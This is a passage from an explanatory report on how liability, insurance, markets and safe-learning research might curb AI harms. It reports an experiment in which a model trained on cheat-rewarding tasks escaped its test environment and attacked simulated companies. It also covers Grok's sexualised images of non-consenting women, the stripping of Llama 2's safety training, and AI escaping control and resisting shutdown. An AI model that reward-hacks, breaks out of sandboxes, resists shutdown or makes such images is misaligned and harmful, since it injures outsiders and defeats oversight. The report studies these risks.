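Some causes of harm to outsiders may also be faults that customers dislike. Anthropic suspects that its models behaved recklessly partly because flawed training tasks had rewarded them for cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 tasks on which models had cheated or could have. In cybersecurity simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked simulated outside companies. Several of Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. Customers who pay for working code do not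 want a model that fakes it, so they have a reason to demand better training, which may also benefit outsiders. How much outsiders would benefit is uncertain, because this was a single experiment by the developer and every target was simulated.

Commercial pressure does less to encourage precautions that mostly benefit people who are not customers. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. A competitor that skipped the monitoring could train its models more cheaply, and its customers might never notice.

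### Grok's sexualised images

In the winter of 2025–26, a harmful use of the chatbot Grok attracted users. Grok is made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok alter photographs that other people had posted. Many asked it to put women into bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok published the results where anyone, including the women, could see them.

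Interest surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. The New York Times counted about 300,000 images from Grok on X in the nine days before and 4.4 million in the nine days after, at least 1.8 million of them sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group did not check how many depicted real people who had not consented. A company that looked only at usage would have seen a great success, although it is impossible to say how many users came for the sexualised images and how many wanted to try a new feature.

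The women in the photographs often noticed the harm at once and knew which product had caused it, so steps two and three of the loop worked. But leaving X would not have stopped other people from altering their pictures, and the users who made the requests got what they wanted.

On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. This made it easier to identify abusers, but the British Prime Minister's office called the change insulting to victims. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. That same day, X said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

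The restriction came about three weeks after the feature appeared, far sooner than the ban on leaded petrol, but governments had to threaten the company first. It was also incomplete. When Reuters reporters later tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another, it still produced sexualised images in most of their attempts, even when they told it that the person pictured had not consented.

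## Whether liability and insurance can supply the missing signal

xAI restricted Grok only after governments had threatened it, and governments cannot threaten every company over every harm. Liability is more general. If the law makes a firm pay whenever its product injures someone, customer or not, harm to strangers costs the firm money too. Insurance can make the firm start paying before any harm has occurred.

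Suppose an AI company has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 million of damage to outsiders. Its managers will probably never see such an accident, so they cannot learn to prevent it by trial and error. But an insurer that covers the damage has to charge at least $100,000 a year to break even on average. If a new monitor halves the risk, the insurer can cut the premium by $50,000, which gives the company a reason to spend $30,000 a year on the monitor even though nothing has ever gone wrong.

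Insurance of this kind depends on liability, because a company that never expects to pay for a harm has no reason to insure against it. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, the legal scholars Weil and Arnold (2025) therefore rejected the idea that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs of their risks.

### When regulation works better

The Harvard economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with safety rules as ways of controlling accidents. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, based the choice on four considerations:

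- Companies often know more than regulators about the risks of their products and the cost of reducing them, which favours liability.
- A company may be unable to pay for all the harm it does, which favours regulation.
- A company may escape a lawsuit because the victims are scattered, the harm is slow or the cause is unclear, which also favours regulation.
- Courts have work to do only after an accident, whereas regulators must supervise everyone all the time, which favours liability.

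These considerations conflict for AI. Developers know far more than any regulator about how they train their models, which favors liability. But 500,000 website owners who each lose $20 to a shopping agent will not sue, someone whose illness takes 20 years to appear may have missed the deadline to sue, and no company could pay for the largest disasters that people fear from AI.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that combining liability with regulation is generally better than using either alone. A regulator who knows little about individual companies can require the precautions that make sense for nearly all of them, and the fear of lawsuits can push the unusually dangerous ones to do more.

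### Damage that a firm cannot pay for

A firm is judgment-proof if it could cause more damage than it could pay for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens the firm's incentive to prevent damage. Someone who owns $30,000 and causes $100,000 of damage loses $30,000, the same as if they had caused only $30,000 of damage, so they have no financial reason to prevent the other $70,000.

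Now suppose that an AI company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and could halve that chance by spending $3 billion a year:

expected saving to society = 0.5% × $1 trillion = $5 billion a year

expected saving to the company = 0.5% × $100 billion = $0.5 billion a year

The precaution would make society $2 billion a year better off but the company $2.5 billion a year worse off, so the company declines it. Its managers may fully understand the risk. They would find the precaution worthwhile only if the company had at least $600 billion to lose.

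The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. The company would then avoid all liability by taking the precaution, saving 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion a year. That is still too little to justify the precaution, but a company with just over $300 billion to lose would take it.

Even these figures may overstate what victims could collect. Much of a technology company's market value comes from profits that investors expect in the future, and those expectations would collapse after a disaster. The shareholders might lose most of their $100 billion even if nobody sued, and then liability would add little to the incentive they already have to prevent one.

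Compulsory insurance could solve the problem in principle. Full cover would cost the company about $10 billion a year, and taking the precaution would cut that to $5 billion. But this works only if the insurer can check that the company has taken the precaution. In one of Shavell's examples, an electricity company worth $200 million has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the company trains its operators, the premium will not depend on the training, and the company may train them less carefully than it would without insurance, when its own $200 million would be at stake.

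Governments could instead let only wealthy firms take part in a risky activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that this can keep out firms that should be allowed in. A chemical company might easily afford its average accident costs of $100,000 a year but not the millions that the worst accident would cost. Shavell's other remedies include criminal penalties and extending liability to wealthier parties who control the firm, such as a parent company.

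### Charging for the disaster in advance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that courts make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which they add to the victim's compensation. If a smaller accident revealed that a company was also running a risk too large to insure, the punitive damages would include an amount for that risk.

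In the example, the company could not pay $900 billion of the $1 trillion in harm. At a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, that shortfall is an expected $9 billion a year. Suppose the fault behind the catastrophe also causes three small accidents a year. Courts could recover the missing $9 billion by adding $3 billion in punitive damages for each accident. If the precaution halved both the number of small accidents and the chance of the catastrophe, it would save the company $4.5 billion in punitive damages, plus the original $0.5 billion in expected liability for the catastrophe. The company would then gain the full $5 billion that society gains, so it would spend the $3 billion on the precaution.

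This works only if small accidents happen fairly often. If they happened once a decade, each would have to cost the company $90 billion, nearly its entire value. If they happened once in 20 years, the bill would exceed the company's value and the judgment-proof problem would return. Discussing his summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepted that the approach would not work very well if developers expected such accidents to be rare.

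People must also trace the accidents to the company. If they traced only one in three, each successful case would have to cost the company $9 billion. Penalties this large would give companies a strong reason to keep quiet about accidents. Some of the organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 found out only because the developer told them, and a developer that expected to pay billions as a result might not have told them.

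Finally, the small accidents must share a cause with the catastrophe. Otherwise the company could spend $1 billion on preventing only the small ones, save up to $9 billion in damages and leave the larger danger unchanged. Weil acknowledged this problem too, and wants the damages to depend heavily on how far the most cost-effective ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large one. A court should add little to the damages if a simple filter would stop a chatbot from inventing refund policies, but it might add a great deal if an agent broke into a hospital's computers because its training had rewarded it for ignoring limits.

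Courts would find these judgements hard to make. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Cristian Trout, 2024) objects that suitable small accidents may be hard to find, that courts would have to improvise their estimates, and that companies would struggle to work out from the verdicts what to fix. The paper proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort, charge developers fees based on experts' estimates of the risk, and return the money to the industry for safety research.

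In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil replied that any programme for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of the risk's size. That is true, but a regulator can require secure test systems after concluding only that the danger is serious. A court needs a dollar figure, and a tenfold error in that figure makes the damages wrong by the same factor.

American law would also have to change. Victims usually have to prove negligence, and courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would apply strict liability, under which a company pays even if nobody can prove it was careless. But the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution would allow few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation. An agent that did $1 million of damage might therefore cost its developer up to $9 million in punitive damages,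 far less than the $3 billion in the example. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt his plan, but an ordinary statute cannot remove a constitutional limit.

He also wants developers to carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. A company that underestimated the danger, or didn't expect small accidents, would then have to persuade an insurer before it could train or release a model.

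### The insurance on sale in 2026

Insurers do not sell cover on the scale that Weil's plan would need. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the German reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. If the hypothetical company bought this policy, a fair premium for a 1% risk would be $500,000 a year. Halving the risk would save the company $250,000 a year, far too little to justify spending $3 billion.

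Leading developers can buy more insurance, but not nearly enough. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) puts OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks at up to $300 million. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case and, according to EconoFact, is reportedly paying part of it from its own funds. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told reporters that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of liability cover if anyone sold it.

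In the registration statement for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be more than any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could cover, according to the National Law Review. Companies list many risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the passage is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence that coverage is limited, because a company that buys insurance is in a good position to know how much is available.

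Insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to *The coverage gap*, one form excludes claims over bodily injury and over harms such as defamation, while another excludes only claims over harms such as defamation. By CSIS's count, more than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose cover for a claim because of an allegation alone.

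Many of these insurers have not yet used the exclusions, and AIG has said it has no plans to do so. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is under "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither mention nor exclude it, according to Hindustan Times. Victims may get paid under these policies, but the insurer has not charged for the AI risk, so a careful company pays the same premium as a careless one.

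An outright exclusion is no better at rewarding care. A company that loses its cover learns that insurers are worried about AI, but it cannot get the cover back by making its AI safer. The signal may also reach the wrong company. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months. A hospital that used a faulty model could therefore bear most of a large loss, although only the developer could retrain the model. People without a contract with the developer can still sue it.

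The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think these worries are exaggerated. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. CSIS accepts that recent products partly support this view. Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about everyday losses, for which a limit of $50 million is often ample, but limits would have to keep growing for a very long time to reach $1 trillion.

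### Thin data and simultaneous claims

Insurers price fire cover using records of past fires, but they have a much smaller record of AI failures to work from. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) examined incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings. The incidents mainly involved misinformation, and the lawsuits mainly concerned intellectual property. An insurer can use these cases to estimate the cost of a false statement or a copyright claim, but can learn little from them about an agent that disables a power grid.

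The recorded losses in CSIS's examples range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot misinformed a passenger to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. For rare disasters, insurers may have no losses to average. Twenty years without a catastrophe would be unsurprising whether the yearly chance of one was 1% or 0.1%, but the higher chance calls for ten times the premium.

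Insurers also know little about how their customers use AI. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025, it found that most of their answers rested on opinion instead of data. If customers know more than the insurer, those with the riskiest systems have the most reason to buy cover, and anyone who buys it has less reason to be careful. CSIS considers this the most fundamental obstacle. It wants governments to license independent bodies to inspect AI systems. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored CSIS's research, developed the idea.

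Simultaneous claims are a separate problem that better inspection would only partly solve. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million claim. It expects ten claims a year, costing $100 million in total. If the claims are independent, $200 million will cover them in about 998 years out of 1,000. If all the customers use the same model and it fails them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other.

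The average loss has not changed, but the insurer now needs access to $10 billion. If investors want an extra 10% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer must collect about $1 billion more in premiums each year. A policy that costs the insurer $100,000 in claims on average would have to sell for about $1.1 million, and few customers would buy it.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon described the same limit to the Financial Times. He said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

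### Insurers that inspected

Steam boilers offer the best precedent for improving safety through insurance. In April 1865, boilers exploded on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana*, and more than 1,100 people died. The next year, Connecticut businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its engineers inspected each boiler before and during coverage, and owners who ignored their advice could lose their insurance. Because preventing an explosion cost less than paying for one, the company spent much of its premium income on inspections.

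Boilers suited this approach unusually well. Hundreds exploded in the United States each year in the late nineteenth century, so engineers had plenty of failures to learn from. An inspector could find a corroded plate or a jammed safety valve by looking. An explosion in one town also did not cause explosions in others, so the company could spread its risks. State laws and engineering codes also contributed much to later improvements, and their effects are hard to separate from those of the insurers.

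Some AI insurers now work similarly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco start-up, requires customers to meet its own standard for AI agents and undergo outside evaluations every quarter. The Hartford company, now called HSB and part of Munich Re, began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026. It expects claims such as water damage caused by a chatbot's incorrect installation instructions. Like boiler explosions, these losses are separate, fairly small and easy to trace.

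The record of cyber insurance suggests that insurers do not automatically inspect the risks they cover. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose study CSIS summarises, concluded that cyber insurers mostly failed as regulators. They competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently and reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped to finance further attacks. An insurer gains from safety only if it can assess the risk and does not lose customers to competitors that inspect less closely.

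### Asbestos and the bankruptcy of Johns-Manville

Insurers covered harm from asbestos for decades without charging for it. Asbestos fibres scar the lungs and cause cancers that may take 40 years to appear. Yet as early as 1918, Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the life insurer Prudential, reported that American and Canadian life insurers generally refused to cover asbestos workers because they assumed the work was unhealthy.

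The workers lost their life insurance because of this warning, but it did not cost the manufacturers much. Workers' compensation laws usually prevented employees from suing their employers, and the manufacturers' liability insurers did not charge them for the coming claims. Companies kept selling asbestos to builders and shipyards for another half-century. The turning point came in 1973, when a federal appeals court held in *Borel v. Fibreboard* that manufacturers were liable for failing to warn the insulation workers who used their products.

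Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It was still profitable and had a net worth of about $1.1 billion, but it faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected its total liability to reach at least $2 billion. A trust for its victims opened in 1988 and soon ran short of money. Since 1995, the trust has paid most of them a tenth or less of the value it assigns to their claims.

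RAND researchers estimated in 2005 that about 730,000 Americans had filed asbestos claims by the end of 2002, and that the claims had cost companies and insurers about $70 billion. Insurers began excluding asbestos from standard policies in the mid-1980s, long after most of the exposure. They have begun excluding AI much earlier in the technology's life. These exclusions give businesses some warning, but they don't offer a discount for taking care.

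Liability eventually made asbestos very expensive, but the company's managers in the 1940s and 1950s did not pay the damages, and many victims received only a fraction of what they were owed. A profitable company can therefore become judgment-proof without a sudden catastrophe, by accumulating liability one customer at a time until it owes more than it can pay.

### The cap on nuclear liability

In the 1950s American utilities would not build nuclear plants without protection from ruinous lawsuits, and insurers would not provide enough of it, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act now divides compensation into three layers, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes as a model for AI. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident. All the reactor owners together then pay up to about $13 billion. Beyond that the act caps the industry's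 liability, and Congress has promised to decide how to compensate any remaining victims.

The middle layer gives owners a financial reason to watch one another. There are about 100 reactors, and each reactor's owner could owe some $130 million for an accident at someone else's plant. This puts a dollar amount on the mutual dependence that led them to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, regards the nuclear scheme as a success and argues that insurers facing rare, very large losses can be expected to act partly as regulators, but does not claim that they could replace regulators altogether.

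The cap is harder to defend as a source of caution. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima accident would cost 21.5 trillion yen, nearly $190 billion at the time. An American owner would pay no more for an accident of that size than for one costing $13.5 billion, so the act deliberately makes the industry judgment-proof above the cap. The government's fee for its own protection did not reward safety either, because it was a plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed rate. A badly run plant paid the same as a well-run plant of equal size.

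*Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the scheme has made the government a modest profit. That is only weak evidence that the price was right, because no American accident has come close to using up the second layer, and an insurer of any rare disaster looks profitable until the disaster happens, even if it charges too little.

An AI version of the nuclear scheme would face its own difficulties. CSIS points out that the nuclear scheme covers about 100 reactors in known places under a single regulator, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. The AI version would still hold back government money until private insurers and the AI industry had paid. Developers would then share part of one another's losses, provided the law could define which failures counted and which companies had to contribute.

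### What share prices can reveal

Investors might see a danger before courts or insurers do, since anyone who foresees a disaster can profit by selling the company's shares. They can also react quickly after a disaster. When the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, shares in Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, fell by about 12% that day, while those of the other main contractors fell by about 3%. An official commission blamed the boosters in June. The economists Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin later studied how traders had identified the right company so quickly.

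But the share price had given no useful warning before the launch. The night before, Thiokol's engineers had argued against launching, and their concerns had not reached the market. Staff at AI developers may similarly know about a danger that investors do not.

The judgment-proof problem also affects share prices. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so a 1% chance of disaster next year should take about 1% off the company's value. The fall would be the same whether the disaster did $100 billion of damage or $1 trillion. Technology shares often move by more than 1% in a day.

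Large pension funds have a wider interest because they also own shares in the companies that an AI failure would damage. They might sensibly press an AI developer to spend more on safety than its own profits justify. They would have to do so by voting and lobbying, since the developer's share price would not reflect losses in their other holdings.

The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who predict an AI catastrophe to trade on their beliefs. According to Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, he argues that signs of the approaching danger should move markets before the catastrophe, so the pessimists could make money and gain credibility while there was still time to act.

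Some milder fears do seem to affect prices. Shares in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, more than doubled in six months, to nearly 200 times forecast earnings, partly because of concern about AI-enabled hacking. Enthusiasm for technology shares could also have raised the price. The rise benefits a company that sells protection, without imposing any loss on developers whose models make hacking easier.

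Interest rates might reveal fear of a much larger disaster. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that people who expect the world to end soon have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates. In a standard economic model, the interest rate after inflation is approximately:

r = ρ + m + γg

Here ρ is people's ordinary impatience, m is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the economy's growth rate, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they grow richer. If investors came to expect a 1% yearly chance of extinction, interest rates should rise by about one percentage point. Nobody has to collect money after the catastrophe for this to work, because people's fears affect how much they save now.

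Optimism about AI also raises interest rates. If γ is 1, one percentage point of additional growth raises the rate as much as a 1% yearly chance of extinction. Rates could rise because investors expect AI to kill them, because they expect it to make them rich, or because governments are borrowing more. Low rates are more informative, since they suggest that most investors expect neither outcome from AI, but investors can be wrong.

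### Bets that cannot pay

Betting on the catastrophe itself would address the risk more directly, but the price of the bet would not measure the danger if the catastrophe would kill everyone. Suppose a contract pays $1,000 if AI kills everyone before 2030. The buyer loses the price of the contract if the catastrophe doesn't happen, and can't collect if it does, because both buyer and seller will be dead. Someone who thinks the catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening should therefore pay no more for the contract than someone who thinks the chance is zero, so nobody could infer anything about the danger from a market price near zero.

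A pessimist can still profit if other investors become more frightened while markets are open, by buying an asset that gains value as fear spreads and selling it before the catastrophe. This is a bet on what other investors will believe and when, so someone who is right about the danger will lose money if the others stay calm until the catastrophe.

Another solution is to pay the pessimist in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. If he has to repay, the bet amounts to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation.

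If he could otherwise have borrowed $100 at 2% above inflation, repaying it would have cost him about $129. The bet is a better deal than the loan only if the chance of having to pay the $200 is below 65%, so he should accept it only if he thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 35%.

But even if he is right, his only gain is the use of $100 until 2030, which is worth little to someone who would rather prevent the catastrophe than spend more before it. A bet large enough to influence an AI company would also require someone to lend a pessimist billions of dollars and wait years to be repaid.

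## Failures that allow no second attempt

If AI killed everyone, no one would be left to collect on a bet that it would, or to fix the AI. Most irreversible failures destroy something for good but leave people who can learn from the loss and change the product.

### What remains after the failure

A death is final for the victim, but other people can learn from it. The crash of TWA Flight 514 killed all 92 people aboard, but the reporting system that followed it benefited later passengers. Even after a disaster that killed a billion people, the survivors could find the cause and prevent a repeat.

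A company can also take an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights. Anyone can then download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer cannot monitor or update those copies, or withdraw them as OpenAI withdrew its flattering chatbot. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them publicly, and Meta could not get them back.

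Users can change a published model as well as copy it. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues reported that they had removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. OpenAI accepts that, before sharing weights, a developer should consider how a malicious person could modify them.

Publishing a model's weights makes a failure easier to trace and learn from, because outsiders can study the exact model years later, even if the developer has deactivated its own copy. It also makes the failure much harder to fix, because the old model stays in use with its faults even if the developer improves the next one.

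A failure that removes people's ability to correct anything is far worse. If an AI system escaped human control and could resist a shutdown, people might notice the failure and understand its cause, but they could not repair it. If the system killed everyone, nobody would be left to notice. Only failures of this kind leave no chance to learn from the mistake and correct it. OpenAI includes them in the range of harms that AI might do, from harm to a single person to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving".

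### The arithmetic of ruin

Suppose that each trial of a technology has a 1% chance of ruin, meaning a loss that ends all further trials. The chance of surviving 100 trials is:

(1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 0.37

A large average gain does not change this figure. If gamblers' money grows by 10% in every trial that goes well and they lose everything in the 1% that go badly, their average fortune grows by 8.9% per trial (0.99 × 1.10 = 1.089) and reaches about 5,000 times the original stake after 100 trials. By then, about 63 gamblers in 100 have nothing. The other 37 each have nearly 14,000 times their stake, which pulls up the average. After 1,000 trials the average is far higher, but only about one gambler in 23,000 has any money.

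An investor who had backed all these gamblers would make money, because the winners would more than pay for the losers. Investors can reasonably think this way about start-ups, which mostly hurt themselves when they fail. But if one company's failure would ruin everyone, there is in effect only one gambler, with no winners left to make up for the loss.

Surviving indefinitely requires the risk to fall quickly. If people learn enough from each trial to halve the risk of the next, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on, the risks never add up to more than 2%, so people have about a 98% chance of surviving any number of trials. If the risk stays at 1%, the sum grows without limit and eventual ruin is practically certain.

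### Why learning algorithms assume that mistakes are recoverable

The same arithmetic arises when computer scientists try to prove that a learning system will perform well. They usually measure the system's "regret", the gap between the reward it earns and the reward a good policy would have earned. Under a standard guarantee, the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero as the system gains experience, but the total regret may keep growing.

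A system might make 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 decisions and 1,000 mistakes in its first million. Its error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, so by the usual standard it is learning well. But if each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that it has avoided a catastrophe has fallen from 37% to about 0.004%.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all such guarantees assume that no single mistake is too harmful. To build in this assumption, researchers may limit how much one action can lose, return the system to its starting point after each attempt, or assume that it can always get from any situation to any other. Some compare the system only with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up. By that measure, a self-driving car that has crashed into a ravine performs perfectly from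 then on, because no other car could do better from there.

If this assumption holds, an algorithm can try everything without risking permanent failure. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) examines what happens to such an agent when some actions cannot be undone. An agent with a strong enough guarantee of eventually becoming optimal must keep trying every action, unless it reaches a situation where it can count on near-perfect rewards forever. It therefore eventually either causes each conceivable event or makes that event impossible. One such event is the agent's own destruction, so it ends up either destroyed or too restricted to destroy itself.

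A cleverer algorithm would not solve the problem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, with nothing to distinguish them in advance. An agent cannot try one and then switch to the other, so it can only guess.

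### Asking for help

The agent needs some way to learn about an action without taking it. In both papers, it can ask a mentor, such as a surgeon supervising a surgical robot, what the mentor would do. The aim is for the agent to avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor while needing the mentor less and less.

Plaut and colleagues (2024) prove that an agent that asks a mentor for help in a shrinking share of situations is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing the safe action in one section does not help the agent identify it in another.

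Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a wrong action has, on average, a 1-in-40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that makes a million decisions and asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It will choose the wrong action about 450,000 times, so it has roughly a 1-in-77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's choices follow a pattern simple enough to learn, and if an action that is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. The algorithm that Plaut and colleagues propose then has two parts:

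- It keeps a set of candidate rules for predicting the mentor's choices, checks them against the mentor from time to time, and gives less weight to those that were wrong. This limits how many mistakes the agent makes.
- It compares each new situation with earlier ones in which the mentor took the action that the agent is considering. If none is similar enough, the agent asks for help. This limits how dangerous any one mistake can be.

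With both parts in place, the total risk that the agent adds to the mentor's own approaches zero as runs get longer, and so does the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help. The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe, in environments where one action can permanently rule out others. Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first formal proof that an agent can do well and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without resets.

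They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the guaranteed limit on requests for help in a run of T decisions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the limit is about 1% of decisions in a run of 100 million when n is 1. When n is 10, the run would have to last 10^44 decisions for the limit to fall to 1%. The agent also has to judge perfectly how similar two situations are, which remains an unsolved problem.

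The need for a mentor may be the most serious limit for new technologies. The guarantee is only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor, and the 2024 paper suggests that people should perhaps avoid applications for which no reliably safe mentor exists. Surgeons can supervise a robot because they have performed many operations, but nobody has similar experience supervising an AI system more capable than any person.

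The 2025 model also leaves out learning from near misses, which aviation relies on heavily. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after surviving a serious case of food poisoning. An agent that could learn this way might need less help from a mentor.

### Doing nothing when unsure

An agent without a mentor may still be able to refrain from acting. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can either follow an existing policy or do nothing, which always earns zero. The policy earns at most 1 per decision. It does well in familiar situations, but its losses in unfamiliar ones have no limit.

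They prove that caution is necessary. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent whose first decision is always to act, without checking how unfamiliar the situation is, can have an infinite expected loss. Many standard algorithms begin this way, by trying every option at least once.

Caution is not always enough. Suppose an agent faces a million decisions, all in situations so unfamiliar that a single bad action could lose as much as a million good ones would gain. Trying an untested policy may lose the agent everything it could hope to gain, but never trying it may mean missing a million rewards. No algorithm can guarantee a good result here, because there is no small trial to learn from.

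When some situations are close to familiar ones, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region and stops acting wherever its results show that the policy does harm. Its average regret shrinks towards zero as long as the mix of situations does not change. The algorithm needs a safe way to do nothing, such as a chatbot declining to answer a question. A surgical robot has no such option halfway through an operation.

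AI developers can use cruder versions of these ideas. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the plans of the AI company Google DeepMind, including the option of training AI systems to check with the user before any important and irreversible action. The systems could also pause or act conservatively when the user's reaction is unexpectedly negative. Commercial feedback may discourage this caution, because an assistant that often stops to ask is less convenient than a rival that goes ahead, usually without bad consequences.

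### The value of waiting

Developers face a similar choice whenever they consider releasing something they cannot recall. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed such choices in 1974, using the example of wild land. People can build on preserved land later, but they cannot easily restore it once they have built on it. Arrow and Fisher showed that an ordinary comparison of average benefits and costs ignores the chance to act on what people learn later, which they lose by building now. This loss matters even to someone who does not mind taking risks. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "quasi-option value".

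Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring the public $100 million in benefits but has a 20% chance of also causing $400 million of damage. Waiting a year would reduce the benefits to $90 million but would reveal whether the model is dangerous:

publish now = $100 million − 20% × $400 million = $20 million

wait, then publish only if safe = 80% × $90 million = $72 million

Publishing now looks worthwhile, since it gains $20 million on average. Waiting is worth $52 million more, because the developer can avoid publishing the dangerous model. If the developer could recall the weights, it would have less reason to wait, since it could publish them, watch what happened and limit the damage.

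Waiting has an advantage only if the developer learns something in the meantime. If publishing were the only way to discover the danger, the developer would know no more after a year, and publishing then would be worth an average of $10 million instead of $20 million. Wildavsky's objection to "trial without error" applies here, because people who refuse every trial may never learn what they are waiting to find out.

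A smaller trial can sometimes supply the information. A developer can offer a model through its own servers for several months before publishing the weights, or publish a weaker version first. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four stages in 2019, from the smallest version in February to the full model in November. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

Waiting can do irreversible harm too. If a model would have helped researchers find a new medicine, patients may die during the delay. If a competitor publishes a similar model in the meantime, the careful developer has given up the benefits without preventing the damage.

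### The first critical try

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that people cannot manage existential risks by trial and error. He defined these as risks that threaten to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or to limit its potential permanently and drastically. People learned to handle epidemics, earthquakes and wars because these happened many times and left survivors. Nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time, so people have to foresee and prevent it.

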